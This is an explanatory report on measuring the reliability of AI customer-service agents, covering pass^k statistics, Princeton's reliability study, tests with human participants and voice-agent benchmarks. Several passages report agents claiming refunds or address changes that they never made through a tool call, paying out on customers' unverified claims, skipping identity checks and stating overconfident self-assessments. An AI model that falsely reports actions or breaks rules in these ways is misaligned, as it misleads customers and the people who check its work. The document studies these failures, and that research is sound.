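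In one banking task, the agent opens a dispute over a transaction and learns that the bank is still reviewing it. The customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid out without checking. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to agents trusting customers' claims in this way.

**Settling on an answer too early.** Shi and colleagues found unjustified assumptions and poor searching in about 23% of failures, the largest group they describe. For example, when a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, many agents assume the question is about credit cards and recommend several without checking the bonuses for other accounts, which are in the documents. A follow-up question would also have prevented the mistake. Searching more doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.2 averaged 18.5 searches per task and Claude Opus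 4.5 averaged 8.7, with similar success. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the failures into groups. More than half of the failures fall outside the four groups described.

**Claiming an action that never happened.** After a customer agreed to a proposed action, GPT-5 sometimes said it would take the action but made no tool call. Mismatches between what the agent said and what it did made up 19% of the violations that Cao and colleagues found in the airline conversations GPT-5 passed. τ-bench counted these conversations as successes because the final database matched the answer key. In 650 of about 6,400 attempts in CRM-Agent-Bench, the reply passed the judge's check but the attempt failed another part of the test, though not all of these involved a false claim. Where one did, the customer could not have told from the conversation that the refund or booking didn't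 exist.

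## How repeated runs measure reliability

Researchers give a system each task several times and count the tasks it completes on every attempt, to find out whether it always fails on the same requests or fails occasionally on each of them.

### pass^k and pass@k

Suppose a test has T tasks, and the system completes task t with probability pₜ. The chance that it succeeds in all of k attempts at that task is pₜᵏ, and pass^k is the average of this chance over all tasks:

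pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ

A measure with almost the same name, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ]

pass@k and pass^k are easy to mix up, but as k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. The Working Prototype's newsletter article *build for reliability* describes pass@k as the ceiling of an agent's performance and pass^k as the floor. pass@k suits a programmer who tests several versions of a program and keeps one that runs, but not a customer, who normally has a single conversation.

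An airline agent with three tasks might always cancel a refundable ticket correctly (p = 1), change a flight correctly half the time (p = 0.5) and never resolve a compensation claim correctly (p = 0), for an average success rate of 50%. Over two attempts at each task, the average chance that both succeed (pass^2) is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 42%, and the average chance that at least one succeeds (pass@2) is (1 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or 58%. Squaring the average success rate would understate pass^2 at 25%.

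pass^k is never below the average success rate to the power k. For k = 2, the difference between them is the variance of the tasks' probabilities, which can't be negative. In the example, the variance is 0.17, which is exactly the gap between 0.42 and 0.25. For larger k, the result follows from the shape of the curve xᵏ. The curve bends upwards, so the average height of several points on it is at least the height of the curve at their average (Jensen's inequality). The two are equal only if every task has the same probability of success.

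pass^k also can't exceed the average success rate, and it equals it only if the system always succeeds or always fails on each task. Its position between these limits therefore indicates how unevenly the system performs across tasks. Of two systems with a pass^1 of 80%, one that always fails on the same fifth of the tasks has a pass^3 of 80%, and one that fails on every task one time in five has a pass^3 of 51%.

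### Four runs on the banking tasks

Shi and colleagues ran each of the 97 banking tasks in τ-Knowledge four times. GPT-5.2 with a command line completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 0.4% (0.255⁴) in all four runs, which is less than one task. It actually completed nine tasks, or 9.3%, in all four.

The published figures for one, two, three and four runs contain enough information to work out the rest. For example, a task with three successes in four runs adds three quarters of a task to pass^1, half to pass^2 (because three of the six possible pairs of runs are both successes), a quarter to pass^3 and nothing to pass^4. Only one combination of whole tasks matches all four figures:

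| Successes in four runs | Tasks expected if all were equally hard | GPT-5.2 with a command line | GPT-5.2 with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| 1 | 41 | 5 | 14 |
| 0 | 30 | 59 | 57 |

Using the command line, GPT-5.2 failed 59 tasks in every run, about twice as many as would be expected if all tasks were equally difficult. It completed nine reliably, and its results on the other 29 varied from run to run.

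The search tool in the last column uses a model called Qwen3 to match questions with documents. It had slightly fewer successes, 96 against 99, but completed 13 tasks every time instead of nine. That difference of four tasks could be chance, but first-try success is a poor measure of how steady a system is. With a command line, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had similar first-try rates of 22.4% and 20.6%, but Claude completed 10.3% of tasks in all four runs and Gemini completed 4.1%.

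Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer. Annotators read 194 of the conversations and found four in which the customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. At that rate, a perfect agent would complete only about 92% of the tasks in all four runs, so pass^4 slightly understates an agent's reliability.

In later tests, Shi and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on the first try and 20.6% in all four runs, a measure called pass^4. If all tasks had been equally difficult, a 37.4% success rate would have given a pass^4 of only 2.0%. GPT-5.5 completed 20 of the 97 tasks every time, and these tasks account for 55% of its successful runs. Shi and colleagues conclude that pass^4 more than doubled from the 9.3% of GPT-5.2 with a command line. Compared with GPT-5.2's best result, 13.4% with the search tool, pass^4 rose by about half, as did first-try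 success. GPT-5.5 had an advantage, though, because it could choose among three ways of searching, while GPT-5.2 had only one at a time.

For a customer, pass^1 is the relevant average, but the chance of success depends heavily on the task. With GPT-5.2 using the command line, trying again could help on the 29 tasks it completed in some attempts but not others. It failed all four attempts at another 59 tasks, so retrying those would not have helped the customer.

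Companies often have many customers with the same problem, and pass^4 is the chance that four customers with the same randomly chosen task all get the right outcome. The 20 tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in all four runs are candidates for the agent to handle alone, and the company could send the rest to human representatives. But four successes are weak evidence about any one task, since an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time will get four in a row 41% of the time. The company would need many more runs of those 20 tasks and a way of recognising them early in a conversation.

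### Small errors over a long conversation

If an agent gets each turn right 98% of the time, independently of the other turns, and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of getting through n turns is 0.98ⁿ. That is 85% for eight turns and 74% for 15 turns, the average length of a MultiWOZ dialogue that spans several domains. At 98% per step, a task with 33 steps, like the longest banking task, would succeed about half the time. To get 99% of eight-turn conversations right, the agent could make only about one mistake in 800 turns.

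Real conversations can succeed more or less often than this calculation suggests. Customers correct misunderstandings, and an agent can often look something up again. If the customer or the agent corrects half of the mistakes, the success rate over eight turns rises from 85% to 92%.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. The older system DAMD succeeded on 65% of tasks with one domain, 34% with two and 12% with three. If its failures in different domains had been unrelated, it would have succeeded on 42% with two and 27% with three. The best pipeline in the same test succeeded on 69% of tasks with three domains, close to the 66% expected from unrelated failures. Tasks with several domains may also be harder in other ways, for example because the customer refers back to an earlier booking.

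### How many clean conversations a low failure rate requires

Companies often want evidence that a serious failure is rare, for example that an agent issues a wrong refund in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Testing 100 conversations without finding a wrong refund is far too few to show this. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the test would still find no failures about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

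The usual standard is 95% confidence. The company needs enough conversations that, if the true failure rate were p or higher, a clean result would have at most a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to n = 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If one fails, it needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

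At 100,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 100 failures a month, or about three a day. A system could therefore complete a test of 3,000 conversations without a failure and still issue about three wrong refunds a day once deployed, although the true number could be much lower.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble live ones and that someone notices every failure. If an AI judge misses half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean conversations support only a claim of fewer than one failure in 500 conversations, or 200 a month. Repeating 750 tasks four times is less informative than testing 3,000 different requests, because failures cluster in particular tasks, as the banking results show. Once a company has used a set of conversations to find and fix faults, a clean result on the same set is weak evidence of how the system will handle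 new customers.

### Twelve measures in four dimensions

pass^k measures only whether the agent succeeds each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a broader definition, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as separate from average performance. The group, based at Princeton University, divides it into four dimensions and measures them in twelve ways:

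| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools sometimes fail, relative to normal |
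| Robustness | Changed formats | Success when field names or date formats change, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Rewording | Success when the request is phrased differently, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
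| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How severe the violations are when they occur |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. They planned to run each task five times under identical conditions, then again with reworded requests, tool faults and changed data formats.

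Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. This is equivalent to greedy sampling, but results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changes in how the provider's computers group requests. A company therefore can't make a hosted model fully repeatable with this setting alone.

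Outcome consistency uses the share of runs that succeed on each task, pₜ:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An early version of the paper mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, reported scores from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table of the results, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

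### Three models on the airline tasks

The results below are from Princeton's pages for individual models: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
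| Mix of actions | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Order of actions | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed four runs in five, yet its outcome consistency is close to GPT-5.5's, because the formula scores a task the same whether the model always fails or always succeeds. Counting the tasks on which each model always succeeded is more useful. The figures fit three runs per task instead of the planned five, because GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would give it. Assuming three runs, results were mixed on seven of the 26 tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded every time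 on at most three tasks, GPT-5.2 on 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the number of tasks a company could hand over to the model thus rose at least sixfold, while the consistency score rose by 0.07.

All three models were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues found across their study. This makes auditing harder, because a reviewer can't rely on the agent checking a customer's identity at the same point each time.

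GPT-4o reworded the requests with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, keeping their meaning, to check whether the models still succeeded as often. GPT-5.2's score of 0.872 means that its success rate fell from 60% to about 53%, a drop that could easily be chance with 26 tasks. The other two models' success rates did not fall, although a model that succeeds only 20% of the time has little room to fall. Averaged over both tests, the 15 models scored between 0.76 and 0.96. The largest drops came on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search. By contrast, a request to cancel a flight leads to the same few tool calls however the customer phrases it.

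All three models scored 1.000 when tools sometimes failed, but the test was mild. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault, after which the testing program itself tried up to three times to recover. At the recovery rates Rabanser and colleagues list, an error would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded from 0 to 100. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success. Its rise from 0.329 to 0.890 probably reflects higher success rates more than better self-knowledge, because the models stated nearly the same confidence whatever their ability. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on the airline tasks, and if a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its success rate plus the gap. That comes to about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5.

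Discrimination matters more if the company wants to send doubtful cases to a human representative. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the airline tasks, the ratings from most of the 15 models gave no useful information about which runs had failed. GPT-5.5's score of 0.720 is better, though it rests on only 16 failed runs. The ratings also come after the agent has finished, so they could prompt a review of a wrong refund but not prevent the refund.

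GPT-4o checked whether the agent in each conversation had changed a booking without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check, or let the customer talk it out of a rule. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the study. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, while the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were about the same at 5% and 6%. Most violations in the study were of low or moderate severity, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each had an average severity above moderate, so each must have committed at least one violation in the most severe class.

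### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in accuracy. They found that it improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

For customer service, the evidence that reliability lags accuracy is weaker than the headline result suggests. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and a weak model can score well on two of the three. Claude 3 Haiku's robustness on the airline tasks was 0.98, so its overall score started at 0.70 and had little room to rise. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, overall reliability closed 63% of the gap to a perfect score and accuracy closed 74%, so reliability improved only somewhat more slowly. Weighting the three components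 differently could widen or narrow the difference.

The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Its only service tasks are the 26 from one fictional airline. Each test used a single scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools and instructions, and another might produce a different pattern. A language model judged the violations, and the overall score leaves out safety so that rare but serious harm isn't obscured by averaging. Setting the temperature to zero may make the models look steadier than they would be in services that use a higher setting. But the group chose its measures before running the experiments, so it couldn't pick them to fit its conclusion.

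Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that a company can identify and keep away from it, while the other fails unpredictably. They argue that reliability therefore needs separate attention even in very capable models, unless a model never fails and so is automatically consistent.

The results for service tasks support part of the objection. GPT-5.5 is both more accurate and more reliable than GPT-5.2 on the airline and banking tasks. Across the 15 models in Princeton's table, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. Part of this correlation is built in, because an overconfident model's calibration improves whenever its accuracy does. So far, a company that switched to a more capable model would usually have got a more reliable one too.

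How accurate an agent must be depends on what it does. For agents that act alone where mistakes matter a lot, Rabanser and colleagues think unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. An agent that only drafts replies can be much less reliable, because a human representative checks its work.

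GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of its airline runs, about half the rate of GPT-5.2 four months earlier. Reaching a 99.9% success rate would require halving the failure rate nearly eight more times. The current test would become too imprecise to measure this progress long before then, because a perfect score on 26 different tasks would be evidence only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

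## Tests with real people and with speech

The success rates for current agents so far come from typed conversations in which a language model plays the customer. In 2026, two research groups used paid participants instead, and other groups had the simulated customer speak.

### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people carry out all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant read the instruction normally given to the language model that plays the customer, played that customer in a typed chat with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer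 on the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, as measured by τ-bench's usual check of the final database. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. The rate was lower than with people when four models fine-tuned to behave like users played the customer, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following their instructions. One of these models sometimes opened the chat by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

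To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one covers how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The behaviour scores use this formula, where m is the simulator's figure for a habit and h is the people's:

Similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

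For example, GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across the six scores. The three groups of people averaged 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a realistic upper limit.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index also doesn't reliably show which simulator best predicts an agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated and real customers in each. The average gap was 12 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's gap was as small as the gap between groups of people, although its overall index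 was only 60.3. A developer who only needs a realistic success rate might therefore choose a simulator that doesn't sound like a customer.

### Four differences in behaviour

The largest differences were in style. People often typed fragments, and 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to write full, polite sentences throughout.

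People also shared information more slowly than simulated customers. In one retail task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later wasn't sure which order it was in. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in complete sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. An agent that gets all the details at the start has fewer chances to guess wrongly or forget to ask.

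GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instruction was unambiguous. A fine-tuned simulator called UserLM-8B expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages. It expressed certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

The fourth difference was how customers reacted to errors. When the agent brought up the wrong booking in an airline task, the participant typed "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found. Over all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and people used more accusing language, such as "This is ridiculous". Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by matching words in all messages and did not check that an error came just before each one, so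 the figures are rough.

Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the simulator predicted the agent's success rate less accurately.

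### A pass and a satisfied customer

After each conversation, the participants judged whether the agent had completed their task. They considered it completed in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check and in about 67% of those that passed, so the check's result was almost unrelated to their judgment. They also rated efficiency, smoothness and their willingness to use the agent again nearly the same for passes and failures.

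One reason is that an agent can pass the check without giving customers what they want, for example by correctly refusing a refund that the rules forbid. Of the conversations in which participants said that a company rule had prevented success, 81% passed. The check also rejects any solution that leaves the database in a different state from the answer key, even if the customer would accept it. Some of τ-bench's answer keys are also wrong.

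The participants' judgement is also limited, because they could not see the database. If an agent exchanges the wrong lamp and then reports success, the customer may be satisfied until the parcel arrives. The database is better evidence of that kind of mistake, but it does not record how patiently the agent explained a refusal, which the customer can judge.

A language model is not a good substitute for the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale where the lowest and highest answers are two points apart. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

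### How results varied between speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate varied by nearly nine points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 67.8% with GPT-4o and 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking.

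For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks that GPT-4o, playing both parts, had attempted five times each. They took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks. The researchers aimed for about 40 people in each group and removed personality cues from the instructions so that people would write as they normally do.

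The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, compared with 50% for the simulated customer on the same tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of this pattern could come from sorting tasks by only five runs. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about one time in six, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably not that hard. When the researchers made the simulated customer less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

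The differences between groups of people don't depend on that sorting, because everyone did tasks from the same set:

| US participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The 11-point gap remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The 19-point gap among the oldest participants is less certain because only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% with the other group. The two groups differ in both race and dialect, so the study can't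 show which features of the messages caused the agent's errors.

Among younger participants elsewhere, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries could be due to chance. In this age group, the simulated customer's results were furthest from those of Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Giving it an Indian name and home city brought its results closer to those of Indian participants, but the same kind of change for Kenya moved its results further from those of Kenyan participants.

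Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with the simulated customer and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with people. The participant caused 62.2% of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. An operator who studied only simulated failures would probably spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

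### The same tasks by telephone

Speech makes a request harder to understand and leaves the agent less time to answer. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from the updated τ-bench into simulated phone calls. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices, and another program reduces the sound to telephone quality. The caller and the agent can talk at the same time.

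In the clean condition, callers have American accents, there is no background noise, and they never interrupt. In the realistic condition, callers have various accents, there is traffic or chatter in the background, and the line has dropouts. Callers also interrupt, cough, say "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, and sometimes speak to somebody else in the room. The agents were speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce sound without writing a transcript in between.

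| System | Typed | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | – | 31% | 26% |

Ray and colleagues then added one kind of difficulty at a time to the 114 retail tasks:

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
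|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other speech | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points but barely affected Google's. Differences of a few points on 114 tasks could easily be due to chance, including the apparent gain for xAI's agent when callers interrupted. The accents are synthetic, so the figures are only an indication of how people with those accents would fare.

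### Mishearing and turn-taking

Two reviewers identified the first serious mistake in each of 91 failed calls from two groups of tasks. In 43 of the calls, the task was one that text models completed but most voice agents failed even in clean conditions. Of these failures, 13 began with an error in the agent's reasoning, 10 with mishearing and 6 with an invented statement, such as an agent telling the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. The other 48 failures were on tasks that most voice agents completed in clean conditions but not in realistic ones. Mishearing and faulty reasoning each caused 16 of these failures. The simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures, and the agent caused the rest.

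Mishearing does the most damage at the start of a call, when the agent must identify the caller. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller spelled them letter by letter, and they couldn't move on to the request without verifying the customer.

Turn-taking faults are errors in when to speak. In one call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, Google's agent said "Hello!" in the middle of the customer's first sentence. A minute later, when the customer interrupted to choose which problem to handle first, the agent stopped talking but then stayed silent for five seconds. When the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent broke off and answered, "Sure, take your time."

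The three companies' agents had different weaknesses in realistic calls. OpenAI's reacted fastest, in 0.90 seconds on average, but correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmms" and asides. xAI's ignored more than half of them but cut callers off 84 times per 100 turns. Google's interrupted much less often than xAI's but failed to respond to nearly a third of what callers told it. An agent that waits longer to be sure the caller has finished will interrupt less, but callers will hear more silence.

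### Limited time to reason

A text agent can spend a minute working through the company's rules before it answers. A caller who hears a minute of silence will probably hang up, so a voice agent has to reason quickly or while it is talking.

Results on the clean calls suggest that this limit lowered scores more than mishearing did. OpenAI's voice agent came within six points of GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, in every domain: 71% against 76% for retail, 48% against 53% for airline, and 28% against 34% for telecom. GPT-5, with reasoning, completed 90% of the telecom tasks in text. Most of the gap between the voice agent and the best text model therefore resembles the gap between text models with and without reasoning, though Ray and colleagues did not test this directly.

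Later results fit the explanation. Sierra, the company that created the test, reports in its web article *𝜏-voice* that the best score rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% in April 2026. The model that scored 67%, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, reasons explicitly, and Sierra attributes the improvement to this reasoning. In May, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes it as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning.

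Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* allows a more direct comparison, because it lists several models at both a minimal and a high reasoning setting. These are its figures from early December 2026, for a version of the test called τ-Voice 2.0:

| Model | Success, minimal reasoning | Success, high reasoning | Delay before first sound, minimal | Delay before first sound, high |
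|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26.2% | 37.7% | 0.96 s | 2.99 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 30.8% | 39.8% | 1.12 s | 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 38.0% | 45.7% | 0.97 s | 1.21 s |

The high setting added 8 to 12 points for each model. It also added two seconds of silence for Gemini but slowed OpenAI's models only slightly. In GPT-Live-1, a newer OpenAI system, one model keeps up the conversation and passes reasoning and tool calls to another in the background. Its best version completed 74.5% of the tasks.

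Phonic 1.1 led the December table with 82.8%, ahead of Gemini 4 Live with 75.0% and Grok Voice 3.0 with 71.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Sierra's, because Artificial Analysis and Sierra can get very different results for the same model. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article about OpenAI's May release, gives Artificial Analysis' result for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 as 52.1%, 15 points below Sierra's.

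### Six settings and repeated calls

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) is a harder voice test. Its simulated callers ring a bank, an insurer, a travel company, a healthcare provider or a logistics firm after their request was rejected through self-service. In a sixth setting, the agent guides a pedestrian through a city street by street. The researchers ran each of five voice systems on 144 scenarios five times with background noise and a poor line, and on the nine pedestrian scenarios another five times with clean audio, for a total of 3,825 conversations.

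Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed the most calls, 49.0%, but its chance of completing the same scenario three times in a row was about half that. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43.3% of calls and had a 21.2% chance of three successes in a row. That chance would have been about 8% if all scenarios had been equally hard, so GPT-Realtime-2.1's failures were concentrated in particular scenarios, as they were for the text agents on the banking tasks.

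The subject of the call made a large difference. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67.4% of the travel calls and 20.0% of the banking calls. A company can't safely assume that a voice agent that does well in one industry will do as well in its own.

Bhosale and colleagues measured mishearing separately and found that the systems misheard about one in six spoken credentials, such as account numbers. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, 10.4%. If an identity check needs two credentials and each has an independent one-in-six chance of being misheard, the system will hear both correctly on the first try about 69% of the time.

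Handling the conversation well and completing the task were largely separate abilities. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best of the five systems at ignoring background speech and took turns better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but it completed 1.1% of the calls, compared with Gemini's 39.8%. A system that does little has few opportunities to react wrongly, so a test of conversation handling alone would have ranked Nova near the top.

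### Live calls with people

The callers in τ-Voice and *DUPLEXWORLD* are synthetic. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which the company paid screened participants to speak to two unnamed voice systems about the same everyday matter, such as booking a dentist or ordering takeaway, and then choose the one they preferred. Artificial Analysis turned the choices into ratings like those for chess players, and separately checked whether each system had made the correct final tool call.

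In August, participants most preferred Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting, which had a rating of 1,046 but completed only 74.6% of tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% and had a rating of 908. By the usual formula for such ratings, participants would have preferred Gemini to Grok about 69% of the time. Artificial Analysis notes that in some conversations the system sounded as if it had completed the request when the tool call had failed. People tended to prefer systems that responded quickly and sounded natural.

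Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives a margin of error of about five points for Gemini's success rate and three for Grok's, so the 20-point difference between them isn't due to chance. The difference had narrowed among the newest systems by December, when Grok Voice 3.0 had both a high rating (1,062) and a success rate of 94.8%.

A system that succeeds in most of these calls may still fail at harder ones. Gemini 3.8 Live completed 94.6% of its tasks with people but 30.1% of the τ-Voice 2.0 tasks, which involve more steps and more company rules. Artificial Analysis also leaves out conversations in which the participant strayed from the assigned scenario, as customers often do.

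### What paid role-players leave out

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer is different from having a real need. A participant who fails to get a refund receives the same payment anyway. Real customers might argue for longer, invent a reason that fits the rules, or keep calling until they get a different answer. They also have a reason to check that the money arrived, so they may discover false claims that a participant would not.

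Some participants complained, but they weren't angry about a real problem, such as a missed funeral or an empty bank account. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge how well each participant had played the part and answered the survey, and kept only the conversations that passed. This removed careless work, but it could also have removed people who behaved as awkwardly as some customers do.

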